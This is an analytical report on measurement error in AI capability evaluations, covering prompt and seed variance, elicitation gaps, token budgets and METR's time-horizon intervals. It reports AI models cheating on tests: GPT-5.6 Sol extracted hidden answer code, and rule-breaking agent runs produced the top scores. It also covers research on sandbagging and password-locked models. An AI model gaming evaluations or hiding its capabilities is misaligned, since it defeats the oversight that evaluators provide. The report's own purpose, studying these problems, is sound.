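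Real outcomes are also linked. The 12 questions in Parry and colleagues' ranking all came from one trial, so a forecaster who overestimated how quickly novices learn laboratory work could miss several for the same reason. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.5, the design effect reduces the 12 questions to the equivalent of about two independent ones. Bracher and colleagues note that the usual test for comparing forecasters has no widely accepted extension to forecasts that are linked across places or series.

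Feedback may also arrive too late to inform a decision. The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work, according to METR. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. METR's author proposes about two such trials a year to check the quicker tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with systematic tracking of accuracy. Neither the trials nor the tournaments would provide a score before a release planned for next week, so the developer would have to rely on the forecasters' earlier records.

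### Forecasters who can influence the result

The usual theory assumes that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper. The assumption can easily fail at an AI company. Forecaster A, for example, might work for the developer and be able to cut the second team's computing budget. If the cut lowered the retest score from 50% to 35%, it would save her 150 points.

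A forecast can also change the outcome without any cheating. If B predicts a high score within a year and the developer responds by restricting access, outside teams may never reach that score, and her forecast would then look wrong because the developer acted on it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when forecasts influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

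A partial remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision, such as the best score if the developer restricts access and the best score if it doesn't. Boeken and colleagues show that this removes the circularity if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and nothing else influences both. Ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail, because a forecaster may gain by steering the developer towards whichever option makes the outcome easier to predict.

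An outcome that the forecast can hardly affect is a safer choice. A retest soon after the forecast, with safeguards off and a budget fixed in advance, meets that condition much better than the best score within a year. But it also leaves less time for better tools to appear, so the forecasters' intervals would give little information about what the model might be able to do a year later.

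## How much results change with seeds and prompts

The four approaches differ partly over how much ordinary variation a single reported score leaves out. A single score usually comes from testing one trained model with one prompt. An interval computed from those test results needs little widening if another seed or a reworded prompt would have barely changed the score, but it is much too narrow if the score could easily have been ten points higher.

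### Training seeds

Training a model twice and changing only the seed produces two slightly different models. Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter language models this way for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). The standard deviation of the models' scores, averaged over training, was 1.1 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 2.2 points on COPA, a reasoning test with only 100 questions. It was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions.

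These figures are well below the 95% margins of error from the choice of questions, which were 4.0 points on HumanEval and 8.3 on COPA. A 95% margin is about two standard errors, so the gap is smaller when the figures are compared with standard errors instead. On Big Bench (Hard), which has 6,511 questions, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.9 points, larger than the standard error of about 0.5 from the choice of questions.

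Variation between training seeds adds no error to a decision about one finished model, because the developer will release that model, not the average of ten she might have trained. It does matter for forecasts of the next model, and when the evaluator trains the model further before testing it, for example to remove its refusals. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the fine-tuning seed, and the resulting variation was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model once and tests it once can't measure this variation.

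### Sampling seeds

A finished model also gives different answers on different runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each on mathematics tests, including AIME'24, which has 30 questions. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because the standard deviation for 30 independent pass-or-fail questions can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Their main results, from ten seeds per model, mostly show standard deviations of 3 to 6 points on the AIME tests. Even with that smaller variation, most of the models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from one small DeepSeek model were not significantly better than the original, contrary to several published claims. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend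 at least ten seeds for tests this small.

Agents' scores also vary between runs, although a longer test averages out more of the variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The standard deviation between runs was about 1 to 2 points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

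With the temperature set to zero, the scores varied at least as much as before, and one model's average with the simpler scaffold fell 11 percentage points, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Results on individual tasks can also vary widely between attempts even when the average is fairly stable. With the other scaffold, the same model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. For an attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked and try again, 52.9% is the more relevant figure. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one agent scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

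Repeated runs may help less than in Miller's example, where they could remove up to two thirds of the variance. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that differences between tasks made up 59% to 95% of the variance on a programming benchmark, so unlimited runs would remove only 5% to 41% of it. On *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, the standard deviation across three seeds was under half a point, and the choice of questions caused more error.

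### Serving software

Some variation comes from the software that runs a finished model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on four benchmarks with five such programs and a reference program. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and set the temperature to zero. In most of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between the best and worst program was under 6 points. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small DeepSeek model that scored 78.5% on a mathematics test with the reference program and 61.9% with another. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards, varied by 8.9 points.

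Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to default settings, which an evaluator can correct, and partly to small numerical differences from methods that speed up the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only which component a program uses to compute attention, a central step in these models, altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

Hardware may add to this variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24 when they ran the same model on five computing clusters. But chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of five averages of ten seeds each, so hardware probably explains only part of the 8-point difference.

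Averaging more runs on the same system cannot remove these differences. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same point about temperature and scoring method, and recommends reporting both the score and how much it changes with such choices. Evaluators and users of a closed model often get the same serving software. Evaluators have more reason to try several kinds of serving software with an open model, because anyone can run it on any software.

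### Prompt wording and answer format

Much of the concern about prompts began with *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). They changed only details such as colons, spacing and capital letters, not the meaning, and measured accuracy on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. On one task, Llama 2 13B's accuracy varied by 76 points between formats. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was much smaller, at 7.5 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

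Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so using the same prompt for every model doesn't make a comparison fair. When Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 20 models on 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million test items, in which paraphrasing the prompts also changed the models' scores and ranking.

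The answer format can affect scores more than the wording of the prompt. Madaan and colleagues compared two versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the standard version, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. In the "cloze" version, the evaluator checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability of following the question. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% on the standard version and 60.6% on the cloze version. The ten small models scored 26% on the standard version, about what guessing would give, and 37% on the cloze version. Across 70 models, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.92, so the two versions rank models similarly. But a safety threshold is a fixed score, and a model could be above it in one format and 18 points lower in the other.

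### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Rigid scoring can exaggerate how much results change with the prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of this. It tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, and concluded that earlier studies had often mistaken the effects of rigid scoring for a weakness of the models. The traditional scoring method compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers. With that method, Gemma 2's scores on a science test had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another AI model judged whether the written answers were correct, Gemma 2's standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and all seven models had standard deviations between 0.5 and 2 points on that test.

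These models scored above 80% on the science test, which leaves less room for variation than a score near 50% would. Individual answers also changed more than the averages did. In a check by human graders, 73% of questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% did.

Training explains some of the improvement. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that almost all models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive than their base models, and that smaller models are more sensitive than larger ones. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that recent models no longer need carefully worded examples, but that their results can still depend on the requested output format, the available tools and how a conversation is divided into turns.

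Newer models seem less sensitive to wording, at least on question-and-answer tests with sensible scoring. The evidence is weaker for agents, which depend heavily on tools and output formats. The newest model that Hua and colleagues tested came out in April 2025, so their results may not apply to the models that developers are now testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Measurements on dangerous-capability tasks

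The most direct evidence comes from a joint exercise by government AI institutes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open models, called E and F, on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, InterCode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder tasks). Each model attempted every task ten times with each of three prompts: the standard one, one that asked for explicit reasoning, and one that combined step-by-step instructions with an example.

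| Model and test | Standard prompt | Reasoning prompt | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, InterCode | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| F, InterCode | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| E, Cybench | 10.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |

The standard deviation between prompts is about 3 points for both models on InterCode and under 1 point for model E on Cybench, where the scores were too low to vary much. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only three prompts. Even if the two models' results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the InterCode standard deviation is about 2 to 9 points.

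A HiBayES analysis found no significant effect of the prompt. But it estimated a single prompt effect for both models and both benchmarks, and Seah and colleagues warn that their intervals stayed wide despite the ten runs. Temperature had a clearer effect. Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39% of its value as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. (The list of key findings attributes the decline to model F, apparently by mistake.)

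Chance also affected the results. On InterCode, model E both succeeded and failed across attempts on 49% of the tasks, and model F on 57%. In one task, the prompt referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error.

Evidence from other security tests is limited. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites a finding that up to 35% of single-run verdicts on AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack an agent, changed on a rerun. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of cyber skills that could be used for attack or defence, ran each model once to save resources and gives no error bars. It argues that averaging over many tasks reduces the influence of any one response. Averaging does reduce the effect of chance variation between runs, but it does not correct for a prompt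 that raises or lowers scores across the whole test.

### Adding the prompt to the variance

Suppose an evaluator has n tasks, runs each one k times in total, and divides the runs evenly among m prompts. If the effects of tasks, runs and prompts are independent, the variance of the average score is

variance = σ²(task)/n + σ²(run)/(nk) + σ²(prompt)/m

The first two terms come from Miller's formula. The third is the variance between the average scores that different prompts would get. This is a simple case of generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the method to language models that grade people's writing. The full theory also allows for interactions, such as a prompt that helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

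Suppose the model in the invented cybersecurity test attempts each of the 40 tasks five times and averages 30%. The standard deviations are 0.38 between tasks, 0.256 between runs and 0.06 between prompts. For pass-or-fail results, the squares of the first two must add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The figure for runs is realistic, because one model in Hochlehnert and colleagues' study averaged 28.7% on 30 questions with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds, which implies a value of about 0.26.

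Without the prompt term, the variance is 0.1444/40 + 0.0655/200 = 0.0039, which gives a 95% margin of about 12 points. Using a single prompt adds 0.0036, which nearly doubles the variance.

| Design | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs per task, ignoring the prompt | 200 | 12.3 points |
| 5 runs per task, one prompt | 200 | 17.0 points |
| 50 runs per task, one prompt | 2,000 | 16.7 points |
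| 8 runs per task, each with a different prompt | 320 | 12.8 points |

Running the same prompt ten times as often barely changes the margin of error, but running eight different prompts once each removes most of the extra error. With only one prompt, the margin stays above 11.8 points no matter how many tasks the evaluator adds.

If an evaluator used one prompt and reported the 12-point margin as a 95% interval, the interval would cover the average over prompts only about 84% of the time. That figure depends on the 6-point standard deviation, which is twice the InterCode figure. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the correct margin is 13.6 points and the reported interval has about 92% coverage. If the InterCode result is typical, intervals that ignore the prompt are only somewhat too narrow, and the choice of tasks is a much larger source of error.

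### The average prompt or the best one

The formula treats prompts as a random sample and estimates their average score. That suits a developer who wants to know how the model will do for ordinary users, but a safety evaluator often needs to know what someone could do by trying several prompts and keeping the one that works, as a person trying to break into a computer system would. If one prompt scores 45% and seven others each score 28%, the average is about 30%, but 45% is a better guide to what that person could do. On InterCode, the standard prompt was the best of the three for both models, and averaging in the other two would have lowered model E's score from 67.5% to 64.1%.

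The highest observed score is usually partly luck. Suppose eight prompts are equally good and the model's true average with each is 30%. With one run per task, each prompt's score on the 40 tasks varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.256/√40, or about 4 points. The highest of eight such scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the evaluator would expect to report about 36%, or about 33% with five runs per task for each prompt. An ordinary confidence interval around the highest score does not account for this selection effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about choosing the best run after looking at the results.

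The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure its score on another. Fresh runs on the same tasks would remove the luck of particular runs, but the chosen prompt might still happen to suit those tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) used separate data to select among runs of coding agents. Six pairings of agent and model each made 52 runs, trying to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The researchers used one set of flights to pick the best program from three runs, then scored it on a million other flights. The selected program was reliably better than the program from a single run, but comparing two pairings on three runs each often ranked them in the wrong order.

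Their experiment shows another danger in taking the maximum. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the agent could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Without them, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An evaluator who reports the best of many runs should therefore first check how the model achieved that score.

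Even an unbiased score for the best of eight prompts is only a lower bound on what someone could get by trying more prompts. If prompts' true averages are normally distributed around 30% with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of eight averages 38.5% and the best of 100 averages 45%. Nobody knows whether the distribution stays normal that far out. The evaluator could report both the average over prompts, with its interval, and the best prompt's score on fresh tasks, with the number of prompts tried. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), a study of 132,000 prompt variants, found that prompts with higher scores also gave less variable results, so the best prompt's score may need fewer runs than the average over prompts.

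### Measuring the prompt term

Evaluators could settle how large the prompt term is by running the same dangerous-capability tasks on current frontier models with many prompts, ideally written by different people who had not seen the results. The prompts should differ in wording but not in the help they give. *Hidden Measurement Error* sets a similar condition and also requires the answer format and scoring to stay the same. Evaluators should vary the format, scoring and serving software separately.

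Running 20 prompts once on each of 40 tasks would take 800 runs per model. At $200 a run, which is plausible for long agent tasks, this would cost $160,000. If the true standard deviation across prompts were 6 points, its 95% interval would typically be about 4 to 10 points after subtracting the variation expected from chance between runs. If it were 1 point, the interval would be about 0 to 4.5. The tasks should be ones the model solves about half the time, since a large prompt effect can look small on a test like Cybench, where both models scored around 10% or less.

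If the standard deviation across prompts turned out to be near 1 point, evaluators could keep using one good prompt and spend their budget on more tasks. At around 6 points, a single-prompt result would need a much wider interval, and evaluators would do better to divide their runs among several prompts.

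## How far a test can misstate what a model can do

Changing the prompt can raise or lower a score, so an evaluator can remove much of the effect by averaging scores across prompts. Weak elicitation only lowers the score, because a better-resourced team can reuse the first team's tools and settings, so its best result should be at least as good, apart from chance. People disagree about whether an interval can account for the gap between the two teams' results at all, since the first team can't tell how large it is.

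A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, and it makes the interval less likely to contain the score the best available method would get. If the first team's method would score 30% on a large population of tasks and the best available method would score 40%, the first team's 95% interval would include the higher score in about 72% of samples of 40 tasks, but in less than 1% of samples of 400.

### Scaffolds and tools

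On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Barnett and Thiergart recount in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt, and 100% with several attempts, when it used a scaffold from Google's Project Naptime that supplied tools such as a debugger.

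Effects that large are not typical. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds using public results for 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. Most scaffolds built for a particular benchmark gave higher accuracy than a general-purpose one, and in the best cases a model reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But on GAIA, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. Nearly all these comparisons use the same general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, so the gains would look smaller against a better baseline.

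For recent coding agents, a more polished scaffold often makes no clear difference. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial scaffold, and with ReAct, a simple loop of actions and observations. The model did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, or about half. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with METR's own in only 14.5% of samples. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of 0 to 8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, and the 95% intervals for all but the largest included zero.

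These results don't rule out moderate effects, because the intervals are wide and METR tested only two models. The scaffolds in the second comparison also differed by up to 40 times in how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) they used per solved task. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with the cheaper scaffold.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

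The token budget now accounts for some of the largest gaps on cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests AISI ran with Irregular, a security company. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the average success rate, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On simulated attacks with many steps, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator.

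The token budget can greatly change a measured time horizon. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) compares several ways of using more computing power on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It uses one simple scaffold throughout. The table gives average gains in percentage points. The starting budgets are those typically used in published evaluations, or the top of the range where these vary.

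| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions | Ten shorter attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | +11.7 (1 to 10 million) | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 (7.3 to 10 million) | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | +0.3 (16 to 30 million) | +14.4 | +2.8 |
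| HealthBench (medicine) | +0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | +14.2 | +28.3 |

The columns overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 tasks. The size of the gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's summary of the same work gives a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks because it starts from 1 million tokens.

Whether repeated submissions help an attacker depends on whether he can tell a right answer from a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later submitted a different answer. Repeated submissions added 9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, and 25 when they also told the model whether each answer was right. Somebody breaking into a computer usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked, while somebody following a laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks.

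An evaluator can check whether the score is still rising when the token budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and divide it by log₁₀(2), or 0.301, to get a rate per tenfold increase. If a score rises from 40% at 25 million tokens to 42% at 50 million, the rate is 6.6 points. They count a rate below 1 point as a plateau. By that standard, none of the ten models that attempted AISI's capture-the-flag tasks had reached a plateau at 50 million tokens. Evaluators often report the score at the plateau, but METR (2026) points out in a note on measuring ability that this score is undefined if the curve never levels off.

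Other models level off early. Seah and colleagues found that a much larger token budget barely improved their model E's performance on Cybench. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that most models stopped improving on the same benchmark after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. When METR quadrupled Opus 4.5's budget with Claude Code to 32 million tokens, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. So an evaluator can't assume that a budget large enough for one model or set of tasks will be enough for another.

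### Fine-tuning and gains after release

An evaluator with access to a model's weights can fine-tune the model on the task. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested how well this works in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the full skill without the password. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which evaluators may lack if a model's skill exceeds their own.

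In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made the hidden skills harder to recover. Some prompting methods still worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered the skill in their most resistant models. An evaluator who had relied on prompts for that task would have concluded that the models couldn't program well. A model might also underperform deliberately, although METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to have done so.

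Outsiders can also find better methods after a model is released. Davidson and colleagues (2023) measured the gains from such methods by asking how much more training compute developers would have needed to get the same improvement. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the 2023 study found that some techniques were equivalent to a 10-fold to 100-fold increase in training compute. An agent scaffold called LATS was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase. These figures are old, and an evaluator would need to know how quickly scores on her own test rise with training compute to convert them into points. If scores rose 8 points per tenfold increase, the 10-fold to 100-fold range would correspond to 8 to 16 points.

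Some gains in capability after release require no new method, because falling token prices let many more people afford budgets that once only a well-funded laboratory could. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. An ordinary criminal could already pay for such a run, so a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens measures the model with far fewer tokens than a criminal could use.

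### Errors that raise the score

Cheating, faulty scoring and leaked tasks can make a model look more capable than it is. The clearest case of cheating comes from METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

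METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Each interval leaves out uncertainty about which scoring rule to use, and the upper end of the first interval is below the other two estimates. The strictest rule is not necessarily the most accurate, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. In a cybersecurity evaluation, breaking into the scoring system may even be evidence of the skill the evaluator wants to measure.

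METR usually looks for suspicious runs by hand, with language models and with keyword searches. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This removes the cheating that somebody notices, but the amount left is hard to estimate from earlier models because the rate of cheating can change quickly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

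Automatic scoring can also overstate what a model can do even when the model doesn't cheat. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average success rate of 38% on software tasks under automatic scoring. METR's reviewers also checked whether the code was documented, adequately tested and ready to use, and concluded that the automatic scores overstated the model's ability. Automatic scoring can also understate ability. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks.

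Leaked tasks raise a score because the model may remember the answer. Training on similar tasks can have a similar effect without a leak. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only about 14 tasks mattered for part of METR's time-horizon trend, and that many of them were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises of the kind developers already train on. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, asks the evaluators it funds to keep a representative set of tasks private and to measure how much better models do on the public ones. If a model scores 45% on public tasks and 30% on private tasks of equal difficulty, the 15-point difference estimates the error in the public score, and this estimate has its own standard error.

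A leak can therefore hide an elicitation gap. If leaked tasks add 15 points to a score and weak tools take 15 away, the score looks right, but it will be too low on the next test, with new tasks. An evaluator should estimate the two errors separately instead of assuming they cancel.

### A warning, a margin or a record of past gains

Supporters of computed intervals recommend the simplest way to report the gap, which is to leave the interval unchanged and add a caveat. For the invented model that solved 12 of 40 tasks, the evaluator would report 18% to 45% and describe the scaffold and token budget, including whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. But a caveat that "performance may be higher with better elicitation" applies equally to a gap of 1 point and one of 60, so it gives a developer little help in deciding whether the model could reach the 50% warning level.

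If the evaluator always adds a fixed safety margin of 15 points to the upper end, the interval becomes 18% to 60%, which includes the warning level. This rule is easy to apply and hard to manipulate in favour of a particular model, but the measured gains vary widely. A 15-point margin would have been far more than the gain from a larger token budget on SWE-Bench Pro, and far too little for GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, where the score rose by 66 points at the first attempt. A margin wide enough to cover that rise would put almost every model over the warning level.

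The evaluator could instead use a distribution of past gains, as in the earlier conformal example with nine retests. Suppose she now has 20 of them. In ten, the score rose by 2 points or less. The other gains were 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 66 points. If the new case is exchangeable with these, the conformal method gives the following upper limits for a second team's score on the 40 tasks:

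| Stated coverage | Gain added to 30% | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 50% |
| 90% | 30 points | 60% |
| 95% | 66 points | 96% |

Most retests changed the score little, but a few changed it drastically, and the 95% limit depends heavily on one extreme case. The rise from 5% to 71% can't be applied to high scores in percentage points, because a model at 70% can't gain 66 points. On the logit scale, the same rise is 3.8 units, which would take a model from 70% to 99%.

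Nobody appears to have published such a distribution for dangerous-capability tests, and published gains would be a poor substitute. They would probably overstate the typical gain, because researchers are more likely to write up a jump from 5% to 71% than a week of work on a scaffold that made no difference. But each retest is limited by its budget, so its result is only another lower bound on what the model can do.

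### Whether past gains can give an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. Success on a test proves that a model has a capability, but they argue that failure is weak evidence that it lacks one, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. A model that fails may succeed with new scaffolds or further training. A model that can do only some parts of a dangerous task might also learn the rest from material in its prompt, which is hard to predict from the failed test.

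A safety decision arguably needs only a good estimate, which is a much weaker requirement than proof. If better-resourced teams have gained less than 30 points in nine cases out of ten, that is useful evidence about the next case, even though a gain of 60 remains possible. Open Philanthropy takes a similar position. It wants evaluations to aim for reliable upper bounds on what agents can do within available budgets, and has invited research on measuring and predicting the gains from better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning.

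The two sides disagree less about misuse than they first appear to, because Barnett and Thiergart accept that an evaluator testing for misuse needs to find only what an attacker could find. An attacker has a budget and a limited set of tools, so a record of how much similar efforts raised earlier scores is relevant. But a model acting on its own might use abilities that its evaluators never elicited, and past retests provide no information about those.

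Even for misuse, the estimate depends on the next model gaining about as much as earlier ones did, and the evidence for this is mixed. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones, so margins based on old models could be too small. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from splitting a budget into parallel attempts on all five benchmarks they tested. Combining these gains in a single distribution would hide both trends. The evaluator should keep separate records for each source of improvement and give recent models more weight, although that leaves her with fewer cases for each source.

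The reply is the stronger argument when misuse has a stated budget, because a developer who declines to estimate the gap still has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision then relies on a guess nobody can check. But Barnett and Thiergart are right that no record of past gains can establish the absolute limit of what a model could ever do.

Evaluators could check how well such estimates work by retesting models that already have published scores. One team would fix the upper limits in advance, using only gains measured on older models. Other teams would then retest newer models with a stated budget and the best tools they could find, and publish every result, including those that showed no gain. With 30 independent retests and limits meant to hold 90% of the time, evaluators might accept the method if at least 25 scores fell below their limits. A method whose limits actually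 hold 90% of the time would pass about 93% of the time, while one whose limits hold 70% of the time would pass only about 8% of the time. Thirty retests of closely related models would provide less evidence than 30 independent ones.

The token budget is the easiest place to start. AISI is developing ways to forecast performance at high budgets from runs with lower budgets, and a forecast made from results up to 10 million tokens can be checked at 100 million within days. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of 40 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens would cost about $2,000 per model. Forecasts of gains from new scaffolds and fine-tuning would take longer to check, because somebody has to invent the better method first.

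## METR's time horizon: a published interval checked against later estimates

METR's time horizon is a good case for checking whether later estimates fall within carefully computed intervals, because METR has published intervals for it since 2025 and has measured some of the same models again with more tasks. The measure also matters for safety, because METR prioritizes measurements used to assess the risks from AI acting autonomously.

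### From human times to a horizon

The suite METR adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). A single very slow attempt affects this mean less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that a task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

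The AI model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's human time, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. For any other success rate p, the horizon is

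h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a 50% horizon h of 12 hours and a slope β of 0.6, roughly METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour and 11 minutes. With a slope of 1, it would be 3 hours.

A model's success rate on an individual task at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that included GPT-5's estimated horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

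### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR's tasks come in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, so the results are not independent. METR allows for this with a hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Draw task families at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks in the same way within each of those families.
3. Draw the model's attempts in the same way within each of those tasks.
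4. Fit the curve again and record the 50% horizon.

The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons recorded over many repetitions. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times.

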